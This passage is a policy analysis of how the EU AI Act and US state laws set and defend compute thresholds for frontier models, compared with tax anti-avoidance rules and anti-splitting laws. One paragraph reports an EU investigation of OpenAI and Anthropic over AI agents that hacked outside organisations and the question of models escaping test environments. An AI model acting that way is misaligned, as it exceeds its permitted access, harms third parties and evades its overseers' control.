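The EU had already combined a numerical presumption, a way to rebut it and a power to designate companies below the thresholds in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it passes financial thresholds and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It can contest the presumption with sufficiently substantiated arguments that "manifestly" call it into question.

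The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use the DMA's "manifestly" test, although the word does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. In the DMA, the test helps the Commission decide whether to open a longer market investigation into a company's arguments. The AI Act has no such later stage, so the Commission uses the test to make its final decision. A provider could argue in court that the Commission is asking for more than the AI Act requires. But under both laws a rebuttal succeeds only "exceptionally", so borrowing the DMA's standard is at least defensible.

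*ByteDance v Commission* (2024) shows how hard the test can be. The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance met the numerical thresholds but argued that most of its market value came from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger without the surrounding services that keep users loyal to its rivals. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It found that the company's worldwide value showed its financial capacity, and that TikTok had grown very quickly in the EU and strengthened its position even after competitors launched similar video features. It also found that the Commission had applied the correct standard of proof.

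Other companies had more success with their rebuttals. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important enough gateways to designate, although all of them met the numerical thresholds. After investigations lasting about five months, it reached the same conclusion on Apple's iMessage and on Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. These cases suggest that a rebuttal works when a company can show that its service is not an important gateway despite meeting the thresholds. An AI provider has a comparable argument if it can show that its model performs poorly despite a high compute count.

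iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, went the other way. It did not meet the DMA's numbers, because it had too few end-users. The Commission opened an investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated it on 29 April 2024, almost eight months later. It found that iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold required, and that its end-user numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that the rest of Apple's products discouraged tablet owners from switching, and that app developers could not afford to ignore such an attractive group of customers, especially for games. Apple then had six months to comply.

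The iPadOS decision rested mainly on facts about Apple's market, which change slowly. A decision on an AI model would rest mainly on the model's capabilities, which the provider can change with further training during the investigation. If a designation took eight months, competitors might also release one or two stronger generations in that time, and the provider could argue that its model no longer matched the most advanced ones. The AI Act sets no deadline for the decision, whereas under the DMA the Commission must aim to finish such investigations within 12 months.

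The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split a service artificially to stay below its thresholds. Article 52 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule, so even if the Commission can prove that a provider set out to avoid the compute threshold, it must still show that the model is capable or influential enough to be designated as posing systemic risk.

### Changing the threshold itself

Designation applies to one model at a time, but the Commission can change the rule for all models through a delegated act under Article 51(3). It can move the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators alongside it.

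The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law. Moving the 10^25 figure is clearly within the power, because the legislature named that figure when granting it. A delegated act that replaced compute with something unrelated to capability, such as company revenue, would probably not survive a challenge. Either the European Parliament or the member states as a group can block a delegated act within three months, extend that period by another three, or revoke the power altogether.

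Whether to raise or lower the threshold is disputed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but the threshold has not changed since.

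Raising the threshold would ease the burden on mid-sized developers whose models are no longer at the frontier, but it would also make the rules easier to avoid. At 10^26 FLOP, a provider could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a distilled or carefully optimised model without notifying anyone, and the Commission would have to rely on designation for more models. If the threshold stays where it is, every provider of a model that has fallen behind the frontier can file a rebuttal. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. With tens of models expected to pass the threshold, handling these rebuttals could use up the staff time that designation needs.

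Adding a benchmark would do more to prevent avoidance than changing the compute threshold. If a delegated act presumed that any model reaching a certain score had high-impact capabilities, the provider of a strong distilled model would have to notify the regulator, the duties would apply from the moment the model reached that score, and the burden of proof would shift to the provider. But the benchmark would be open to the same disputes and manipulation as California's abandoned performance clause.

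If the Commission never adopts an update, somebody could try to force one in court. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones, which a regulation had required by December 2013. But Article 51(3) has no deadline, and the words "when necessary" leave the Commission a good deal of discretion.

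### What the Commission did in 2026

The Commission can also clarify Annex XIII by delegated act, but it has not treated this as urgent. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's internal list of priorities postponed the criteria for designating models. LexisNexis noted that it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption during the year. The Commission can already designate models under the seven criteria in Annex XIII, but providers below the threshold have no further guidance on how it will weigh them.

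In July the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The Commission may demand the same access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including to its weights and source code, and may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act.

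The regulation does not cover the procedure for designation. The interim measures are also of limited use against avoidance. A provider below the threshold has no duty to assess systemic risks until the Commission designates its model, so it cannot infringe that duty. Before imposing them, the Commission would have to find some other infringement, for example of the documentation rules.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 29 August the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one group of developers, reportedly including makers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. A second group, of more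 than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, received questions about transparency and copyright. A provider that ignores a request or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October. Its account differs slightly from Mondaq's in describing the replies, from 30 or more companies, some of them Chinese, as concerning safety and security. It adds that the Commission has not named the companies and that a request does not imply an infringement. These requests are not designations, but they could help the Commission find models to designate, since a provider's documentation contains its compute estimate and the method behind it.

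The Commission then turned to companies well above the threshold. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The answer also affects which models the Commission can designate, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps a powerful model purely for such work may therefore be beyond the Commission's reach at any level of compute, unless that internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

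The Commission has 36 evaluators to handle these investigations and a growing number of providers above 10^25 FLOP, so it is unlikely to designate more than a few models a year. That might still be enough, because few companies can build a model below the threshold that matches frontier models, and a couple of well-reasoned decisions would show the others how the Commission interprets Annex XIII. But the Commission first has to notice such a model, and notification, its most useful source of that information, starts only above the threshold.

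### How the American states keep their definitions current

California's vetoed SB 1047 contained the closest equivalent to the EU's power to change the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds for covered models and for fine-tuning every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill required the agency to consider factors including the compute used for models likely to cause critical harm and any similar federal thresholds. These instructions also mattered legally, because California's courts allow the legislature to delegate such decisions if it settles the basic policy itself and gives the agency adequate standards.

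The agency could not have singled out one model. To cover a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, it would have had to lower the threshold to that level for every developer. The $100 million cost condition would still have applied, so a model that cost less than that to train would not have been covered. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered, and the agency's power would not have resolved that objection.

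SB 53 takes a more cautious approach, under which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions and the legislature is free to ignore them. The Department must review the definitions every year, taking account of technological developments and of thresholds in federal law and international standards. Even if everyone agrees on a change, the process is slow, because a bill passed during 2027 in response to the first recommendations would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency statute could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

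New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and report every year. The office may well notice that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have become dangerous, and its reports could persuade the legislature to act. But the statutory definition of a frontier model does not let the office add such models, however capable they are, and the Illinois definition gives regulators no such discretion either. Illinois's independent audits will give the state more information from 2028, but only about large developers the law already covers.

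The states' approach is easier to defend on grounds of predictability than of safety. Developers commit computing budgets months in advance, and a company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in California can establish before it starts that it will owe no duties under SB 53. A European provider planning the same run also knows in advance that it will have to notify. The EU rules create uncertainty only for models below 10^25 FLOP that turn out to be unusually capable or popular, and since their duties start only after a decision, the provider cannot incur penalties for the past. That uncertainty is a modest drawback compared with the benefit of being able to regulate such models. The states mostly save administrative work, because no agency has to judge capabilities, defend its judgement in court or hire people able to do both. But the company with the 8 × 10^25 run can be fairly sure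 that its model will remain outside California's law until at least January 2028, even if it proves to be the most capable model on the market.

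## How do general anti-avoidance rules in tax law work?

In many tax systems, the reason for an arrangement can decide the case, whereas under the AI laws described so far it doesn't matter why a developer stayed below a threshold. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) cancels a tax saving even though the taxpayer has met every condition of the provision that grants it. To apply a GAAR, a court has to examine the taxpayer's purpose and usually what the legislature was trying to achieve. American courts were doing this decades before Congress passed any general rule.

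### Gregory v Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had sold them and passed on the proceeds, she would have received a dividend, which was taxed more heavily than a capital gain. But under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders paid no tax on receiving shares as part of a "reorganization." One kind of reorganization was a company's transfer of assets to another company that its shareholders controlled immediately afterwards.

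Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* describes the transactions in order. On 18 September 1928, United Mortgage formed a new company, Averill Corporation. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her. She immediately sold them for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000. Averill had existed for six days, and according to the facts summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), it did no other business and was never intended to do any.

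The tax commissioner treated the money as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because each step met the statutory definition. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1934, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in January 1935. Neither court based its decision on her wish to save tax. Later judgments still quote the appeals court's remark that nobody has a patriotic duty to increase their taxes, as vLex's *Gregory v. Helvering* shows. Klehr Harrison's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes another passage, which says that if Congress had intended what Gregory did, it would be "of no consequence" that it was all a scheme to avoid tax.

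The courts concluded that Congress had not intended it. The Supreme Court read "reorganization" to mean a rearrangement connected with the business of the companies involved. Averill had no business and served only to carry the shares from United Mortgage to Gregory, so she had followed the form of a reorganization without carrying one out.

The judgment can be read narrowly, as interpreting one word in one statute, or broadly, as allowing courts to disregard any transaction whose only purpose is to save tax. Later American courts developed the broad reading into the economic substance doctrine. Klehr Harrison cites a 2001 appeals court ruling which said that a transaction with real economic effects must still be disregarded if it has no business purpose and its motive is tax avoidance. Under the narrow reading, the outcome depends on the provision's purpose, which a court applying the broad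 reading may never consider.

### The American economic substance doctrine

In the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*, the US Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Before 2010, some courts had accepted either one alone. The New York State Bar Association's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) highlights this change and a new standard for taxpayers who rely on expected profit. The present value of the expected pre-tax profit must be substantial compared with the present value of the tax benefit. An expected profit of $1 million is unlikely to be enough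 for a deal that saves $50 million in tax, although the statute gives no ratio.

The rule covers any federal income tax benefit and treats a series of transactions as one. The taxpayer generally has to prove that it is entitled to a deduction, as in other American tax disputes. A taxpayer that fails loses the benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so a taxpayer who relied in good faith on a lawyer's opinion still pays the penalty (Hodes and Silva 2026, *Codified Economic Substance*).

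The statute doesn't expressly require courts to ask what Congress intended by the provision that the taxpayer used. It also doesn't define "relevant", and it tells courts to decide relevance as if section 7701(o) had never been enacted. This leaves open whether relevance is a separate requirement that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must meet. If it isn't, the doctrine could apply to every transaction that lacks a business purpose, including some that Congress plainly meant to allow. In 2010 the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation gave the choice between financing a company with debt or with equity as an example of a decision to which the doctrine should not apply.

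According to NFTC (2024), a trade association that filed a brief on the point, the US Tax Court asked the parties to a case in July 2024 whether the statute requires a court to decide first whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant and, if so, when it is relevant. The court answered in *Patel v. Commissioner* in November 2025. An eye surgeon had deducted premiums paid to small insurance companies that he and his wife owned, and those companies owed no tax on the premiums. The court held that relevance is a separate question and found the doctrine relevant to this arrangement.

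Five months later, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view in *Liberty Global v. United States*. The 2017 tax reform let American companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries and introduced a new tax on some foreign income. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) explains that the two provisions had different effective dates and that Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, planned to take advantage of the gap. In 2018 the company carried out a restructuring called Project Soy, which generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings that it then sought to deduct. The Treasury had tried to close the gap by regulation, but a district court struck the regulation down in 2022 because it had been issued without public consultation. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine.

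Liberty Global had conceded that the first three of the four steps failed the economic substance test, so the appeal was only about whether the doctrine was relevant, according to Crowell & Moring's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected*. The Tenth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 21 April 2026. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) reports that the majority considered the doctrine relevant at least to any attempt to use the tax code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". The court examined the plan as a whole, even though the doctrine would not ordinarily apply to some of its steps, as Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* notes. The company lost a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine*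 (2026), and Proskauer adds that it also faces a 40% penalty.

The majority's test depends on the legislature's intention, and so returns to the narrow reading of *Gregory*. But it gives taxpayers little help in predicting results, because a gap between two effective dates can be an oversight or a legislative compromise, and the statute's text looks the same either way. In a May brief for another case, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued that taxpayers lack fair notice unless courts define the limits of relevance, and that the doctrine should not affect a choice among options that the tax code allows. By contrast, Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the company's steps farcical. Both may be right, because the company's plan was a weak case for protection, but the court's test could also affect much stronger cases.

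### The United Kingdom's double reasonableness test

The UK enacted its rule in the Finance Act 2013, after a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended a narrow one aimed at the most artificial schemes. The rule covers most direct taxes and applies only to "tax arrangements" that are abusive. Arrangements are tax arrangements if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. This test is easy to meet, so the abuse requirement does more to limit the rule's scope.

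Tax arrangements are abusive if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions concerned. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must also ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree. If respected tax advisers would disagree about the scheme, with good reasons on both sides, the taxpayer keeps the saving. The Act directs the court to consider whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the arrangement used contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

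The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has to prove that the arrangements are abusive and that its proposed adjustments are just and reasonable. HMRC must normally refer the case to the GAAR Advisory Panel before making a final decision to apply the rule. The panel's members come from business and the professions, not from HMRC, and three of them give an opinion on whether the taxpayer took a reasonable course of action. HMRC can proceed even if they consider it reasonable, but a court must take their opinion into account, along with HMRC guidance that the panel has approved. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses may have to pay a penalty of 60% of the cancelled tax advantage.

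The panel gives judges a record of what informed practitioners consider acceptable. It also publishes anonymised opinions so that advisers can learn from cases that never reach court. The drawback of the double test is that a scheme can defeat a provision's purpose and still survive because enough reasonable people thought it acceptable.

### Canada's section 245

Canada enacted its general anti-avoidance rule in 1988, in section 245 of the Income Tax Act. Until then, Parliament had responded to each new avoidance scheme with a specific rule. As the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), these rules made the Act longer and opened further loopholes. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 was $1.2 billion below the initial forecast, largely because companies used old losses in unexpected ways, according to a contemporary account. The general rule was meant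 to interrupt this cycle of schemes and specific rules, and Parliament repealed some of the specific rules when it adopted the general one.

A court takes three steps. It first decides whether there was a tax benefit, meaning a reduction, avoidance or deferral of tax, or a larger refund. To do this, it may compare what happened with what the taxpayer might reasonably have done otherwise. It then decides whether the benefit came from an avoidance transaction, and one such transaction in a series is enough. Finally, it determines the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions the taxpayer used and whether the result frustrates them, which would be abuse. The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit and the avoidance purpose, and the tax minister has to prove clear abuse. If the minister succeeds, a reasonable adjustment cancels the benefit.

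Amendments made the rule stricter for transactions from 1 January 2024. Previously, a transaction escaped the rule at the second step if its primary purpose was genuine and unrelated to tax. It is now an avoidance transaction if obtaining the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. At the last step, a significant lack of economic substance is now an important sign of abuse, though not proof of it. Relevant factors include whether the taxpayer's chance of profit and risk of loss stayed much the same, and whether the expected tax benefit exceeded the expected non-tax return.

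Parliament also gave the tax authority three more years to reassess and added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit for transactions after the amendments became law in June 2024. A taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction in advance. The penalty also does not apply if the transaction was almost identical to one that a court or the tax authority had already accepted in a published decision or guidance.

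### Article 6 of the EU directive and the Halifax ruling

In the EU, the Court of Justice developed a rule against abuse before the legislature wrote one for corporate tax. Halifax, a British bank, wanted to build call centres. Banks can't reclaim most of the value added tax (VAT) on their costs because they charge no VAT on most of their services. Halifax could reclaim less than 5%, so it routed the building work through companies in its group that could reclaim all the VAT.

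In *Halifax* (2006), the court set two conditions for abuse. The transactions must produce a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the provisions they formally comply with, and it must be clear from objective factors that their essential aim was to obtain that advantage. National authorities may then tax the group as if the abusive transactions had not taken place. They may not add a penalty for the abuse itself, because a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

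Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 requires every member state to have a similar rule for corporate tax. Member states have applied it since 2019 and may adopt stricter ones. They must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law, and if the arrangement is not "genuine", meaning it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. The threshold for purpose is lower than the "essential aim" in *Halifax*, but the rule does not apply to an arrangement with valid commercial reasons, even if tax was one of its main purposes. If only part of an arrangement is genuine, the tax office ignores only the artificial steps. The directive does not specify who bears the burden of proof, and it leaves penalties to national law.

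Two other rules treat purpose and benefit differently. The principal purpose test of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is now part of many tax treaties. A taxpayer loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless it is established that granting the benefit fits the treaty's object and purpose. In practice, the taxpayer therefore has to show that it respected the law's purpose, whereas in Canada the minister has to show that it did not. Australia's rule, Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, measures the benefit against a counterfactual, meaning what the taxpayer would have done without the scheme. Some companies won by arguing that they would have done nothing, because the tax on the ordinary transaction would have been too high. Since 2013, courts have had to disregard the tax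 cost when choosing the counterfactual, but the choice is still difficult. In August 2025 the High Court ruled against the tax commissioner by four votes to three in a case involving PepsiCo, and the majority did not accept that his alternatives to the company's actual contracts were reasonable.

The table sets out the four main rules as they stand today.

| Element | US, section 7701(o) | UK, Finance Act 2013 | Canada, section 245 | EU, Article 6 |
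|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Any federal income tax benefit | Advantage in most direct taxes | Less tax, later tax or a larger refund | Advantage in corporate tax |
| Arrangement | Transaction or series | Any arrangement | Transaction or event, alone or in a series | Arrangement or series, or part of one |
| Purpose test | Taxpayer needs a substantial non-tax purpose and a real change in its economic position | Tax advantage was a main purpose | Tax benefit was a main purpose | Tax advantage was a main purpose |
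| Test of the law's object | None in the statute; the Tenth Circuit considers it under "relevance" | Nobody could reasonably think the arrangement reasonable, given the provisions' principles and policy | Result misuses or abuses the provisions | Advantage defeats the law's object, and the arrangement is not genuine |
| Burden of proof | Generally the taxpayer | HMRC, on abuse and on the adjustment | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, minister on abuse | Left to national law |
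| Consequence | Benefit disallowed | Just and reasonable adjustment | Reasonable adjustment to deny the benefit | Arrangement ignored, tax recalculated |
| Penalty | 20% of the underpaid tax, 40% if undisclosed | 60% of the advantage | 25% of the benefit, none if disclosed | None in the directive |

### Deans Knight: staying just outside a bright line

A company in Canada can deduct past business losses from its profits for up to 20 years. Under section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act, it loses this right if a person or group acquires control of it, unless it carries on the same or a similar business. The courts use a bright-line test, under which whoever holds enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board has control. Lawyers call this *de jure* control. *De facto* control is looser and can rest on influence alone, such as that of a large lender.

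Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research and food additive company, had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits in 2007, but by November it had only six months of cash left. It could not use the deductions itself, so it looked for someone to pay for them. In 2008 it made an agreement with a venture capital firm, Matco.

Forbes first became the subsidiary of a new parent company, Newco, which took over its assets and liabilities and left only the deductions in Forbes. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a loan that it could convert into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, which together made up 79% of the equity. Newco kept the other 65% of the votes, so Matco never had a majority. Matco also guaranteed that Newco would receive at least $800,000 for its remaining shares, whether or not Newco sold them.

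The contract gave Matco much of the power that a majority shareholding would have given it. Without Matco's consent, the company could not issue shares, pay dividends, change its by-laws, sign contracts or wind itself up. It could do nothing except consider a business opportunity that Matco would find. The company could refuse the opportunity, but the guaranteed payment would then lapse. Newco also had to use its best efforts to give the company a three-member board of two named Forbes executives, who would later resign, and one Matco nominee.

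An agreement of this kind can count towards *de jure* control if every shareholder signs it. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through his own holding company, which didn't sign. The contract required Newco to buy back the debenture and pay Matco $1 million if anyone acquired control.

Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to invest in corporate debt. The old drug company took the fund manager's name, raised just over $100 million from investors in March 2009 and used the money to buy corporate debt. It then deducted nearly $65 million from its tax base for 2009 to 2012. Everyone agreed that nobody had acquired control as section 111(5) defined it. The Tax Court found that the arrangement was tax avoidance but not abuse. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Matco had "actual control", and the renamed company appealed to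 the Supreme Court.

In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one. Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. He found that reason partly in the rule's history. A 1958 version removed losses when new owners bought more than half of the shares, and a commentator soon pointed out that a buyer could escape it by acquiring a single share before the end of the financial year. In 1963 Parliament changed the test to one of control, and the finance minister complained of "trafficking in the shares" of companies with nothing left but their losses. Rowe described Parliament's aim, which had stayed the same, as preventing unrelated parties from acquiring a company to use its losses against income from another business, for the benefit of new shareholders.

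On this view, *de jure* control was a rough proxy. Parliament had good reason to prefer it, because a *de facto* test would have caught arrangements that had nothing to do with trading in losses. Rowe gave the example of a lender whose harsh terms made a struggling company dependent on it, which such a test would have caught even if the lender never used its influence. He concluded that Parliament, by choosing a clear test, had not permitted everything that fell just outside it.

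Rowe also criticised the appeal court for replacing *de jure* control with "actual control". He said it should have compared the result of the transactions with the reason for the rule instead of creating a second legal test. The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the deductions connected it with its past. Matco had obtained what Rowe called the "functional equivalent" of control by splitting up the usual rights of a majority shareholder and acquiring them by contract. The company had no real freedom to refuse Matco's opportunity, because it needed the money and could do nothing else. Rowe added that *de jure* control remained the test in ordinary cases, and that a transaction that stopped short of it was not necessarily abusive.

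Justice Côté dissented. In 1988 Parliament had defined *de facto* control and used it in many provisions of the same Act, but had not added it to section 111(5). She inferred that Parliament had meant to allow arrangements that gave influence without a voting majority. She thought that a foreseeable gap Parliament had left open was probably intentional, and that the general rule should not punish taxpayers for using it. The court had reasoned this way in *Alta Energy* (2021), when it allowed a company to use a tax treaty with Luxembourg because Canada had knowingly left the exemption open to such use.

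Her practical objection was the loss of certainty. A bright-line test lets both sides of a deal know their position in advance and reduces the cost of disputes. An investor considering a company with old losses would now have to guess how many contractual protections were too many, and some investors would avoid businesses that needed rescuing. She said that functional equivalence had "no known boundaries", and asked at what point taking charge of a company becomes acquiring it. In her view Matco had only arranged the deal, and the Tax Court had accepted evidence that Newco was free to keep its shares. Since abuse was at best unclear, she would have given the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt.

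The majority answered that the rule affects only transactions whose main purpose is avoidance, usually designed by well-advised parties who can weigh the risk. The company's prospectus had warned investors that the tax authority might challenge the deductions. Côté thought this proved little, because such warnings are standard.

The majority seems to have the better argument about Parliament's intention. Parliament could have kept a narrow test either to permit loss trading or to leave ordinary lenders alone, and decades of speeches and amendments point to the second reason. Côté's objection about certainty is harder to answer. The majority doesn't say how many of its rights Matco could have kept. An investor with 35% of the votes, a board seat and a veto over new debt is probably safe if the company keeps its old business, since section 111(5) allows even a complete takeover in that case.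 If the business changes, the investor's position is much less clear.

Practitioners also read the ruling differently. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the general rule will probably apply to a taxpayer who achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision prevents. Ding (2023), in *Blurred Lines*, sees the ruling as a step towards a regime driven by results. BLG's *Deans Knight*, by lawyers who represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in the case, gives a more reassuring reading because the court rejected the lower threshold of "actual control".

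### Do the rules change behaviour?

Tax authorities appear to use general rules rarely and to win more often than they lose. Between 2005 and 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada decided six appeals on section 245, the country's general rule. The government won *Mathew*, *Lipson*, *Copthorne* and *Deans Knight*, and taxpayers won the other two, *Canada Trustco* and *Alta Energy*. In the UK, the GAAR Advisory Panel published its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule took effect, on a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. It has published well over a dozen since, nearly all against the taxpayer. In the US, examiners needed senior approval to invoke the codified economic substance doctrine until 2022, when the IRS relaxed its procedures. Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* reports that examiners have since raised it more often, with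 mixed results in court.

These figures are weak evidence about deterrence. Authorities choose which cases to bring, and taxpayers with weak cases often settle. If a rule works well, companies abandon their schemes before anyone else hears of them, so the statistics can look the same whether a rule deters avoidance or nobody takes it seriously.

Leaving aside fees and interest, a tax avoidance scheme with no penalty is worth trying if it has any chance of success, since the worst outcome is paying the tax that was due anyway. Suppose a scheme saves tax of B, the authority has probability p of both discovering it and winning, and the penalty is a fraction f of the saving. The expected gain is then (1 − p) × B − p × f × B, which is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + f). Canada's 25% penalty lowers the break-even probability from 100% to 80%, the American 40% penalty to 71% and the British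 60% penalty to 62.5%. Even under the British rule, a company that cares only about money would try a scheme with an even chance of failing. Fees, interest and bad publicity lower the actual break-even points.

Deans Knight did not face a GAAR penalty because its transactions predated the 2024 amendments. In 2014 it had deposited about $21.6 million with the tax authority to limit interest, and Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced that the company would forfeit this sum. The deposit equals about 33 cents per dollar of deductions claimed, although it may include some interest. Forbes's finance chief had expected to sell the deductions for 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. Buyers may have paid so little partly because a court could later disallow the deductions, in which case the general rule was already affecting prices. But Forbes was also nearly out of cash and in no position to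 bargain.

Few statistical studies have examined the adoption of general anti-avoidance rules, and they have trouble isolating a rule's effect. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The Effect of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule on Corporate Tax Avoidance in China*, compared listed Chinese companies before and after China introduced its rule in 2008 and found less avoidance afterwards. However, the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which alone gave companies less reason to avoid tax. Because the law took effect across the country on a single day, a before-and-after comparison has difficulty separating the two effects.

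The OECD working paper *Tax Planning by Multinational Firms* (Johansson, Skeie, Sorbe and Menon, 2017) used about 1.2 million observations of company accounts from 46 countries and estimated that large multinationals' effective tax rates were 4 to 8.5 percentage points below those of comparable domestic companies. Multinationals shifted less profit out of countries with strong anti-avoidance rules, but companies there also faced higher compliance costs. The paper groups several kinds of anti-avoidance rules together, so it can't show how much a general rule adds to specific ones. Countries with strict rules may also have better-staffed tax authorities, which would reduce profit shifting regardless of the rules.

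## How do other laws with numerical thresholds stop splitting?

A general anti-avoidance rule covers any arrangement a taxpayer might invent. Laws with a numerical threshold often add a narrower rule against splitting one large thing into several small ones. These narrower rules differ mainly in what the authority has to prove.

| Rule | Number protected | What the authority must prove |
|---|---|---|
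| US ban on structuring cash transactions | Bank reports on cash above $10,000 | The customer knew about the reports and split the transactions to prevent one |
| US merger-notification rule | Deals above $133.9 million (2026) | The parties used a device to avoid filing, and the substance of the deal required a filing |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users | The company split a service to get around the numbers |
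| EU procurement directive | €5,404,000 for building works (2026–27) | The split keeps the contract outside the directive |
| UK VAT directions | £90,000 of taxable turnover in a year | The businesses have close links, and their total passes the threshold |
| Tax-treaty rule on construction contracts | Usually 12 months at one site | Related companies' periods of connected work add up to more than the limit |

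### Purpose: cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, adding together a customer's transactions on the same day. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday triggers no report. In 1986 Congress made this kind of splitting, known as structuring, a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements" and allows up to five years in prison. Although the statute uses the word "evading", it criminalizes a form of avoidance, because the customer tells the bank nothing false.

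Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), owed a Nevada casino $160,000 in gambling debts. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A jury found that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to prevent the reports.

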